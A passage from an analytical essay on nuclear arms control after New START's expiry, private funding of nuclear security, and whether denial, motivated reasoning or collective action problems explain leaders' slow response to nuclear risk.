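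New START had weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and the following month Putin suspended Russia's participation, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought merely confirmed what Russia was already doing. For the treaty's last three years, both sides said they were observing its limits, but neither could properly check whether the other was.

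New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Putin had offered to respect its central limits for another year, but accounts of the American answer differ. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, discussed a news report that American envoys had made a handshake deal with the Russians to stay within the limits for six months while they talked. Lewis and Stein pointed out that without inspections or agreed definitions, either country could do much as it liked, for instance by loading more warheads onto submarines when they returned to port. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, later wrote that President Donald Trump had turned down Putin's offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had instead called for a new era of arms control that included China.

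If the handshake deal existed, its six months ran out in August without leading to treaty talks. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations on a successor treaty should have started "yesterday" because such a complex agreement would take a long time, as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Russia suspended the old treaty and has an interest in looking willing to negotiate, but Peskov was right about the time required.

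### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The official text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points. Three concern United Nations reform, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

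They set no date for this dialogue and no limit on any weapon. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) confirms that they announced no arms control negotiations. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. Eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three countries were discussing a joint promise to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The declaration contains no such promise, so this more concrete idea seems to have been dropped.

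Nothing binding had followed by early December. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, though he allowed that the leaders' meeting might bring detailed discussion closer (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), in Russian). Five days later, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov was more encouraging, saying the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's topics (Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026)). The two officials may have meant different things by dialogue, but neither described a negotiation over numbers.

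Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the meeting a missed opportunity. He pointed out that these three countries, with Britain and France, had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, when they also expressed a desire to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. The leaders in Shenzhen therefore promised slightly less than the five countries had in 2022. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since about 2010, with no tangible result on arms control.

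The 2026 talks between Trump, Xi and Putin could still lead to an agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev left their 1986 summit in Reykjavik without one, but signed the INF Treaty fourteen months later. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also notes that Xi, in his published remarks, did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Reagan and Gorbachev's governments already had detailed proposals and negotiators who knew them. The three governments in 2026 had neither a text nor a timetable, and China still had an obvious reason to resist equal limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

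Trump recognised the risk without acting on it. On the morning of the summit, he told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, and that cutting the American arsenal was hard for him to do. The American military stockpile is about 3,700. His remark was offhand, and others will dispute the number, but disbelief in the danger hardly explains why the United States keeps so many more weapons than he said a country needs.

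### What private money has paid for

Wealthy people can pay for the research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy that governments draw on, though they cannot limit a country's arsenal themselves. The best example is the origin of the Nunn–Lugar programme. In 1991 the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set up, funded a Harvard study of what might happen to nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union. Ashton Carter, a physicist who helped lead the study, briefed Nunn and Lugar while they were preparing their law. The grants were tiny compared with the billions that Congress later spent.

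Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, made the largest single commitment. In 2001 he pledged $250 million over five years to create the Nuclear Threat Initiative with Nunn, although much of the pledge was in shares of AOL Time Warner, which soon lost most of their value. In 2002 the organisation provided $5 million to help remove about 48 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, enough for at least two weapons, from a poorly guarded research institute near Belgrade. The American government wanted the uranium removed but lacked the legal authority to pay for the environmental clean-up that Serbia's government asked for in return.

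Warren Buffett took a similar approach in 2006. He offered the Nuclear Threat Initiative $50 million towards an international reserve of reactor fuel, on condition that governments added $100 million. The reserve was meant to guarantee countries access to fuel, so that they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Governments contributed the money, and the reserve opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. Also in 2006, Buffett pledged shares then worth about $31 billion to the Gates Foundation, roughly 600 times as much as he offered for the reserve. He had often described nuclear weapons as one of humanity's gravest problems, so he is unlikely to have thought the danger trivial. He may well have seen few ways for a private donor to reduce it, whereas vaccines and schools can absorb billions.

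Private donors spend little on nuclear security. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, put philanthropic spending on it at about $47 million a year in the early 2020s. Climate change is also a global risk that mostly governments must address, yet the ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors worldwide gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to limiting it in 2023, some 200 to 340 times the nuclear figure. Wealthy donors as a group are evidently willing to spend on global risks, but something about nuclear risk puts them off.

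The field also depends on very few donors, which became clear when the MacArthur Foundation left. MacArthur had been the largest private funder, giving more than $100 million between 2014 and 2020 and supplying over half the budget of some organisations. Its goal in those years was to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and reduce existing stocks. Outside evaluators found no clear path to that goal, and in 2021 the foundation announced that it would make its last grants by 2023. The decision fit its policy of making large, time-limited bets, but it was badly timed, since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

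For a few months in 2022, it seemed that cryptocurrency money might fill the gap. That February, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, launched a charitable Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that they would probably be unable to honour many of their promises. Nuclear security had been a minor part of the fund's work, so the field mostly lost the prospect of a large new donor, though some groups also lost grants they had been counting on.

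Remaining funders include the Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which runs a pooled fund for nuclear weapons policy. Foundations publish their accounts a year or more late, so total giving for 2025 and 2026 is hard to calculate, but acknowledgements in published work name some of the donors. Kristensen and colleagues, whose warhead counts journalists and governments around the world rely on, thank Carnegie, Ploughshares, two smaller foundations and individual donors. If one or two of these funders changed their priorities as MacArthur did, the public could lose one of its main sources on how many nuclear weapons exist, while France, Britain and others are disclosing less.

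### Private shelters

Some wealthy people have prepared to survive a disaster instead. Evan Osnos (2017) interviewed several of them for his New Yorker article *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich*. Steve Huffman, a co-founder of Reddit, had laser eye surgery partly because glasses and contact lenses would be hard to replace after a collapse. An investor kept a helicopter fuelled and had a bunker with air filters. In Kansas, the developer Larry Hall turned an underground silo for an Atlas nuclear missile into luxury flats and sold whole floors for $3 million each.

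Osnos asked Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, how many of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of refuge, in the United States or abroad. Hoffman guessed "fifty-plus percent". This popular statistic is a poor one, because it was one man's guess about people he knew in a single industry and region. Hoffman also said that the decision overlapped with buying a holiday home, so the figure would include owners who mainly wanted a place for holidays. Osnos looked for people with shelters and could not say how common they were among the rich. His interviewees talked about earthquakes, pandemics, political unrest and public anger at the technology industry, and nuclear war was not their main fear.

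The article is better evidence about incentives. Suppose a man has $3 million to spend and faces a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that would certainly kill him. A shelter that halved his own risk would raise his chance of survival by 1 in 40. If he spent the money on grants that cut the chance of the catastrophe from 5% to 4.9995%, his chance of survival would rise by only 1 in 200,000, so the shelter is 5,000 times better for him. But if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the grants would save 50 lives on average, and the shelter one-fortieth of a life. These figures are invented, but a difference of this kind will arise whenever someone can buy protection for himself while the benefits of prevention go to everyone.

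Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, told Osnos that he disliked his colleagues' interest in escape, and that he would ask those who feared an uprising of the poor how much they had given to a homeless shelter. A billionaire can buy a bunker and also fund arms control, and the article doesn't show how many do both. But it does suggest that a rich person who fails to support prevention may still believe the danger is real. Governments have also prepared shelters, on a larger scale. From the early 1960s, the US Congress had a secret bunker beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The bunker remained ready until a newspaper revealed it in 1992.

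### No action, too little, or action undone?

Leaders have acted to reduce nuclear risk. They got rid of some 58,000 warheads, kept the number of nuclear-armed countries below ten, and paid to secure a former enemy's weapons. The end of the Cold War made much of this easier, but officials still had to negotiate the treaties, find the money and take the weapons apart.

Whether governments and wealthy people did too little depends on what else they could have done. If every further step would have weakened deterrence and made war more likely, governments were sensible to stop where they did. That is plausible for deep cuts to arsenals, but much less so for more modest measures. Two governments agreed to build a shared warning centre and then abandoned it, though it would not have threatened either side's ability to retaliate. A crisis line connecting all nine nuclear powers would not have done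 so either. It seems fair to say that governments did too little on measures like these. It is also fair to say that most wealthy donors did too little, although they may not have known of much worth funding.

The evidence best supports the view that governments acted late and then let much of their work lapse. The physical cuts have lasted, but the limits and inspections that kept them in place have not, and the number of usable warheads is growing again. Branwen's fourth step would be more accurate if it said that leaders took almost two decades to begin, achieved most of their reductions in about ten years, and then failed to protect the agreements. From that record, one would expect delay and backsliding on other dangers rather than permanent inaction.

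## Is the gap explained by denial or motivated reasoning?

Leaders have called nuclear war a catastrophe for decades, yet they were slow to limit the weapons and then let most of the limits lapse. A possible psychological explanation is that they never fully let themselves believe what they said. Denial can mean refusing to accept a threatening fact or, less obviously, accepting it only in words. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Either would allow a president to sincerely sign a statement about the horror of nuclear war and then return to work untroubled.

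Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce this gap, and some have held up much better than others under repeated testing. Most of the experiments used students or paid volunteers, so the results may not apply to people with power.

### Psychic numbing

In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton spent several months in Hiroshima interviewing survivors of the bomb. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could see people dying around them. Lifton called this "psychic closing-off", and its more lasting form "psychic numbing", in *Death in Life* (1968). In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with the international lawyer Richard Falk, he argued that a milder numbing affected almost everyone who lived with nuclear weapons, including the people who planned their use.

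The evidence for that extension is weaker. Survivors described their own feelings to Lifton, whereas the idea that officials were numb rests largely on how calmly they spoke. Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes the year or so she spent among American nuclear strategists, whom she found likeable and often decent. Their vocabulary worked very well for discussing what weapons did to other weapons but had almost no words for what weapons did to people. As Cohn learned to speak it, she found her own objections harder to express and then harder to keep in mind. This is one person's account of one place, but it gives a believable picture of how numbing might work in an office.

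Officials were willing to count the dead. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then a consultant to the Pentagon, drafted a question for the White House to send to the military chiefs, asking how many people in the Soviet Union and China the American war plan would kill. According to his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the chiefs soon answered 275 million at first and 325 million within six months. A planner could write down such a number without feeling much, but at least one leader was not numb. President Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race," to his secretary of state after a briefing on nuclear war that year.

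The psychologist Paul Slovic found a way to measure numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. People required more than ten times as many lives to be saved for the same grant, apparently because saving 9,000 people seemed insignificant when 290,000 were at risk.

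If feelings work this way, a leader might find a war that killed 100 million people hardly more upsetting than one that killed 10 million. That could help explain why governments tolerated arsenals many times larger than they needed. It doesn't explain well why anyone would neglect nuclear war altogether, since 10 million deaths are upsetting enough to get a leader's attention.

The identifiable-victim effect, a related and more famous finding, has replicated poorly. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that people who had just earned $5 gave $2.38 on average after reading about one hungry girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Lee and Feeley pooled earlier studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no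 difference. Campaigners who assume that one victim's story will always move people more than a death toll are relying on weak evidence.

Experiments on reminders of death also offer little support for this explanation. According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death cling more tightly to their nation and its values. If so, warnings about nuclear war might make people more attached to their country's weapons. In a classic experiment, writing about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for a pro-American essayist over a critic of the country. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment at 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants and found no such effect. Defenders of the theory objected to some of the samples and procedures, but an effect that such a large test failed to detect is a weak basis for explaining nuclear policy.

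### Avoiding unwelcome information

People sometimes protect themselves by avoiding unwelcome information. *Groupthink*, the article in which the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) sets out his model of collective denial, describes two experiments that show this. Participants received several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on intelligence, and the experimenters paid them for estimating their rank correctly. They revised their estimates too little after bad news and came much closer to the correct revision after good news. Some even paid to avoid learning their exact rank. When the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on the person, both the bias and the avoidance disappeared.

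People, including professionals, often discount or avoid unwelcome information. Mutual fund managers trade more after a good year, as if it had proved their skill, but don't trade less after a bad one. The habit costs their investors money. Private investors check their portfolios online far more often on days when the market is up. Many people refuse tests for HIV or inherited cancers even when the test is anonymous and a bad result could not make them lose their insurance.

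The evidence from the ranking experiments is less secure than the medical evidence. Alexander Coutts looked for the same bias in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019) and found no tendency to favour good news. People probably do avoid some unwelcome facts, particularly frightening ones about themselves, but they may not discount every kind of bad news.

The fact most suggestive of denial in the nuclear case is that Martin Hellman could not find any government that had estimated the risk of deterrence failing. Officials might have avoided the question because they feared the answer, but they might also have expected the estimate to leak or thought it would be worthless. American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine in 2022, so at least some officials were willing to hear an alarming number when they had a decision to make.

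### Motivated reasoning

In *Motivated Inference* (1987), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda reported an experiment on motivated reasoning. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the disease. It also made no difference among women when the article described the disease as mild. Liberman and Chaiken found a similar result with coffee drinkers in 1992.

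In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. People therefore have the most room for motivated reasoning when the evidence is ambiguous, and the evidence on the probability of nuclear war is highly ambiguous. People can cite eighty years without a nuclear attack if they want to feel safe, or the false alarms if they want to feel alarmed.

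Motivated reasoning could push estimates of nuclear risk up as well as down. An air force general may want to believe that missiles on high alert are safe because the general's career has depended on them, and a disarmament campaigner may want to believe that they are unsafe for much the same reason.

### When a lucky escape feels like safety

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. It can be a warning about an unnoticed fault, but people often take it as reassurance.

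In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a fictional manager who had cut corners under time pressure before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the craft developed a fault, but the sun's position happened to save the mission. In the third, the same fault occurred with the sun in the wrong place, and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the manager whose mission failed.

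In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to operate a simulated Mars rover that might damage its wheels. In one experiment, all participants saw the same failure data, but some also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those participants chose the riskier option more often. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily thinking failure had become less likely. This is close to the less obvious form of denial, since a person could quote the correct probability and still not act on it.

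Expertise does not seem to protect people. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes another study by the same researchers with Matthew Cronin, in which members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had previously escaped a flood by luck bought less, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

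The effect depends on how people interpret the escape. According to Dillon's *Close encounters*, people who see the event as a disaster avoided become less careful, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened, and notice how much harm it nearly did, become more careful. Visible damage encourages caution. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that participants took fewer precautions against a hurricane after an earlier near miss that did no harm, and that greater general optimism partly explained the change.

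A nuclear false alarm usually leaves no visible damage. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off and bomber crews prepared to do so. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. Somebody had let data from a training exercise into the live warning system.

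One could reasonably conclude that the safeguards had worked, because people checked the warning before acting on it, or that a careless mistake had brought the country a few minutes closer to nuclear war and might have gone worse during a crisis. Not all officials were complacent. Officials moved testing to a separate site, and Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Seven months later a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter to expect others, though he was confident that human checks would prevent anyone from acting on one.

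A harmless false alarm is some evidence that the warning system is robust, but it can also show that false alarms are more frequent than expected, and the second effect can easily be larger. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is robust, so that one false alarm in 1,000 would lead to war, and a 50% chance that it is fragile, so that one in 10 would. After one harmless alarm, the chance that the system is robust rises to only about 53%, and the chance that the next alarm leads to war falls from about 5.1% to 4.8%. But if the president had expected such an alarm once every 50 years and now expects one every 10, the yearly risk of war rises from about 0.1% to almost 0.5%.

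Leaders have sometimes seen a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, as Robert McNamara evidently did with the Goldsboro crash. Dan Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recalls that an American bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 with two nuclear bombs on board. In a top-secret document two years later, McNamara told Pentagon officials that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

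Most people could not draw that lesson because the document was secret. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that secrecy about nuclear accidents prevents the organisations responsible from learning, and that governments often play down the accidents they do disclose. It notes an exception in the US Air Force, which changed its procedures and put placards on weapons in storage after mishandling six nuclear warheads in 2007.

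People inside an organisation may also stop hearing about problems. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote after the Challenger shuttle disaster that managers come to believe their own talk about safety because office politics suppresses contrary information. The paper argues that employees who think their project is noble and their preparations careful can easily miss signs of real danger. Staff at a nuclear command probably think this about their own work, often with good reason.

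### How denial can spread through a group

The mechanisms described so far operate within individuals. Bénabou asked when one person's denial would make denial more attractive to others. In his model, everyone sees the same bad news and each person decides how to deal with it. The model does not rely on people copying their neighbours or assuming that colleagues know something they don't.

A group of people have a joint project, such as a weapons programme. First they all receive news about it. The news is good with probability *q*, in which case the project is worth *G*, and otherwise it is bad and the project is worth *B*. Each person can accept bad news or suppress it and remember the news as good. Then each decides whether to carry on with the project, at a personal cost *c*, or to stop. At the end, each person receives

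payoff = value of the project × [*a* × own choice + (1 − *a*) × average choice of the others]

where carrying on counts as 1 and stopping as 0, and *a* is the share of the result that depends on one's own choice. Before the result arrives, there is a period of waiting. People enjoy hoping for a good result and suffer from dreading a bad one, and *s* measures how strongly they feel this.

Someone who accepts the bad news will stop. Someone who suppresses it will carry on by mistake but spend the waiting period in hope. If suppressing the news costs nothing in itself and people value the future as much as the present, the net gain from denial is

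gain = *s* × *r* × [(*G* − *B*) + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *B*] − [*c* − (1 + *s*) × *a* × *B*]

*f* is the fraction of the others who face the news, and *r* is how confident a denier later feels that the news was good. A person who always faces bad news trusts a memory of good news completely, so *r* is 1. A habitual denier who is aware of the habit trusts that memory less, and *r* falls to *q*.

Other people's behaviour enters this formula only through *f*. When *B* is negative, carrying on after bad news does net harm, and a smaller *f* makes denial more attractive. This is the condition for contagion. A realist whose colleagues are pressing on with something harmful has to live with knowing the damage they will do, and each additional denier makes that knowledge worse. Denial offers relief for a while. When *B* is positive, colleagues' optimism does some good even in bad times, which makes the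 news easier to face. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion" (MAD), a pun on mutually assured destruction.

In a small example of this effect, ten officials share a programme worth 1 if it is safe and −2 if it is dangerous. The news is good 90% of the time, each official's own choice accounts for a tenth of the result, carrying on lowers the payoff by 0.05, and *s* is 0.2. When bad news arrives, one official's total payoff, including hope or dread, is as follows.

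| | This official faces the news | This official denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine face it | 0 | −0.05 |
| The other nine deny it | −2.16 | −1.91 |

When the other officials face the news, they stop, and an official who stops too neither gains nor loses. A lone denier loses 0.05 by carrying on and does 0.2 of harm. That total of 0.25 slightly outweighs the 0.2 gained from pleasant hope, so facing the facts is the better choice.

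When the other nine officials are in denial, they carry on and cause a loss of 1.8 that the remaining official cannot prevent. If that official is a realist, 0.36 of dread brings the total to 2.16. If the official also denies the danger, the damage rises to 2 and the official incurs the 0.05, but feels 0.14 of hope instead of dread, for a total of 1.91. The official is therefore better off in denial. Whether the group is realistic or in denial, nobody gains by being the only one to change, even though ten deniers end up far worse off than ten realists.

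Both outcomes can last only if

(1 − *q*) × (*G* − *B*) < (1 − *a*) × (−*B*)

which is easily true here, since the left side is 0.3 and the right side 1.8. The strength of feeling must also lie within a certain range, in this case between 0.1 and 0.25. Below it everyone faces bad news, and above it everyone denies it.

Telling a group in denial that the danger is worse than it thought may not help. If the programme is worth −3 rather than −2 when dangerous, a denier among deniers gains 0.31 from denial instead of 0.25. A realist among realists also has more reason to stay realistic. In some versions of the model, sufficiently bad news ends the denial, but in others it drives a realistic group into denial. In a hierarchy, subordinates tend to follow their leader into realism or denial, because the leader's choices affect them much more than theirs affect the leader. Persuading one powerful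 person might therefore achieve more than persuading many junior ones.

The model fits officials within one government better than it fits rival governments. Bénabou deliberately assumed that one person's choice to carry on does not change the practical benefit to others of doing the same. In an arms race it usually does, because a country has more reason to build weapons if its rival is building them. Two governments could therefore keep arming without either being in denial.

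The model also shows only that denial could spread this way. Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and relied on official inquiries and case histories. The best evidence he cites comes from the American housing bubble. Managers who packaged mortgages for sale to investors were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the top of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell. They are unlikely to have risked their own money this way if they had secretly expected a crash.

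### Are politicians any different?

Experiments on politicians give little evidence that people in power, with their experience, staff and strong incentives to get things right, reason better than volunteers in a laboratory.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens responded to decision problems. The politicians were more inclined to keep investing in a failing policy because they had already spent money on it, and to stay with an option simply because it was the existing one. The wording of a risky choice also swayed them strongly. The study tested for common errors rather than denial, but a leader with the first two tendencies would find it difficult to abandon an expensive weapons programme.

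In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues tested motivated reasoning by showing 954 Danish politicians tables of figures comparing two providers of a public service, such as schools. Some politicians saw neutral labels, and others learned which provider was public and which private. Each table had a correct answer regardless of the labels, but politicians were much more likely to misread it when that answer contradicted their opinion of private provision. More evidence made them rely more on their existing opinions, although the researchers had expected it to overcome the bias.

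In *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* (2020), Christensen and Moynihan tried a common remedy, telling people that they would have to justify their answer. The politicians then relied even more on their political attitudes and less on the figures, and resisted correction more than members of the public did. Perhaps people whose job is to defend positions respond to a request for reasons by defending the position they already hold.

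Joshua Kertzer made a broader comparison, collecting 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that only 19 of the 162 effects (11.7%) differed significantly between the two groups, so elites seemed to respond much as everyone else does.

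Guntermann and Lenz found that this result held up under many checks but might mean less than it appeared to, because any two groups will look alike when a message affects neither. Only 28 of the experimental treatments had a clear effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. Elites and the public responded differently to 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites. These percentages are probably too high, because elite samples are often small, and picking out large effects in small samples also picks out flukes. The true share is likely to be between the original result and these percentages, and a difference may mean that elites were either more or less biased than the public.

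Kertzer also found that elite and public views on foreign policy matched much more closely once he adjusted for differences such as education and age. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) concludes that elites argue more from their social background than from their expertise, a somewhat stronger claim than Kertzer's. Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

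These people are presumably subject to ordinary bias about nuclear war too. But none of the experiments on politicians was about nuclear risk. A survey about schools takes minutes, while a president may think about nuclear weapons for years, with expert advisers to point out mistakes. I know of no comparable experiments on billionaires or on the commanders of nuclear forces.

### How to tell denial from disagreement

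Denial can be an impossible explanation to refute. If a minister says that nuclear war is unlikely, a critic can call that denial, dismiss the minister's reasons as rationalisations, and treat any annoyance as further evidence of denial. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that followers of Freud could explain any behaviour in this way, so that no observation would count against their theory.

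The superforecasters in the 2024 survey rated the danger much lower than the experts did, but it is hard to attribute this to denial because they set out their reasons at length. They may have been wrong, but calling them deniers would insult them without explaining their estimates, and a sceptic could just as easily call the experts alarmists.

Even rejecting unwelcome evidence can be reasonable. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that people with different prior beliefs should respond differently to the same study. Someone with good grounds for thinking that deterrence works should be suspicious of a report that it is about to fail. Many experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning cannot rule out this explanation. The Danish experiment is less open to the objection, because the correct reading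 of the figures in a table doesn't depend on the reader's opinion of private schools.

Anyone who claims leaders are in denial should therefore be able to say what evidence would show otherwise. The two explanations lead to different expectations in several situations.

| Situation | If the person is in denial | If the person honestly disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong evidence arrives for and against the danger | Responds mainly to the reassuring evidence | Responds to both |
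| A confidential risk estimate is available at no cost | Avoids it | Reads it, and may criticise it |
| The person leaves a job that depended on the weapons, and learns nothing new | Soon sees more danger | Keeps the same estimate |
| Somebody offers a practical way to reduce the risk | Becomes readier to admit the danger | Keeps the same estimate, but may support the measure |
| A colleague asks in advance what would change the person's mind | Names nothing, or moves the line later | Names something and sticks to it |

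No single one of these signs proves denial or motivated reasoning. A president might ignore a confidential estimate because of a lack of time, and a retired general might see more danger because retirement left time to think. Several of the signs together would be fairly convincing, especially if the same person reasoned normally about subjects with less at stake.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, thinks that many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War because they found it too awful to contemplate. He warns that frightening such people further will only deepen their denial. But he also lists simpler reasons for doing nothing about a possible catastrophe. People may think that nothing will work, that the problem is somebody else's responsibility, or that something so unlikely isn't worth worrying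 about. People who believe any of these things may not be suppressing any fear.

Historians could apply some of these tests to the nuclear record. Many officials have sounded more worried after leaving office than they did in it. If their private papers show that they became worried only after they retired, denial while in office would be a good explanation. If the papers show that they were worried all along, they kept quiet for some other reason, such as the politics of the alliance with Western Europe.

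McNamara is the easiest case to check because the evidence goes beyond his memoir. The secret document about Goldsboro shows that in 1963, while running the Pentagon, he told his own officials in private that luck had prevented a nuclear explosion on American soil. He was not in denial about that danger, but the American stockpile kept growing during his first years in office.

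## Could leaders who see the risk clearly still have reason to do little?

The inaction of leaders like McNamara, who recognised the danger while the stockpile grew, may not need a psychological explanation. A government that pays for prevention bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to foreigners, later governments and people not yet born. A leader may also believe that nuclear weapons prevent a worse war, and so see keeping them as the responsible choice.

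### Who pays for prevention and who benefits

Nuclear risk is partly a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each does better by letting others do the work. If the United States and Russia make a war between them less likely, Brazilians and Nigerians also become safer, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests far from the fighting. The Brazilian and Nigerian governments get this protection free, so they have little reason to help pay for it. The United States and Russia have just as little reason to count Brazilian and Nigerian lives when they decide how much to spend on preventing war.

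The benefits also extend to people who cannot vote yet. Governments usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a life saved in fifty years counts for about a seventh as much as a life saved today. Politicians may discount the future more steeply. A president who negotiates a treaty has to quarrel with generals, allies and senators now, but most of the added safety comes under later presidents.

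Leaders also get little credit for preventing a disaster, because no one can see a disaster that did not happen. A president who sends aid after a hurricane can meet the people it helped. But if the hotline between Washington and Moscow has ever prevented a war, historians cannot say when, and the people it saved do not know to credit the politicians who installed it.

Governments are probably less tempted to leave the burden to others with nuclear war than with climate change. Two countries own most of the weapons and would suffer many of the deaths, so the governments best placed to reduce the danger also have a great deal to gain from doing so. Whether they gain enough to act alone depends on how much they would have to give up.

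### When a country should act alone

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a measure cuts the yearly chance of a war killing one billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. On average it saves

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 lives a year

One country would suffer 5% of the deaths, or 5,000, and its government counts only its own citizens. It values each life at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use when they assess safety rules.

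| | That country | The whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved each year | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Value at $10 million a life | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| Net gain if the measure costs $100 billion a year | −$50 billion | $900 billion |
| Net gain if the measure costs $10 billion a year | $40 billion | $990 billion |

If the measure costs $100 billion a year, the country declines, even though the world would gain ten times that amount. Three countries in the same position could split the cost and each gain more than it spent, if they trusted one another to pay. If the measure costs $10 billion, the country should fund it out of self-interest, even if no other government contributes. Free-riding, or leaving the cost to others, can therefore explain why governments neglect expensive measures but not why they neglect cheap ones.

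Some real measures look cheap. The median expert in the 2024 survey put the risk of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people at about 0.24% a year, and expected a secure crisis network between nuclear-armed states to cut it by a quarter, or 0.06 percentage points. That would save at least 6,000 lives a year on average. A country with 5% of the victims would account for 300 of those lives, worth $3 billion a year at the same value per life. Linking nine capitals would cost far less. Expense is hardly the obstacle, but distrust or bureaucratic neglect may be, because no government can build the network alone.

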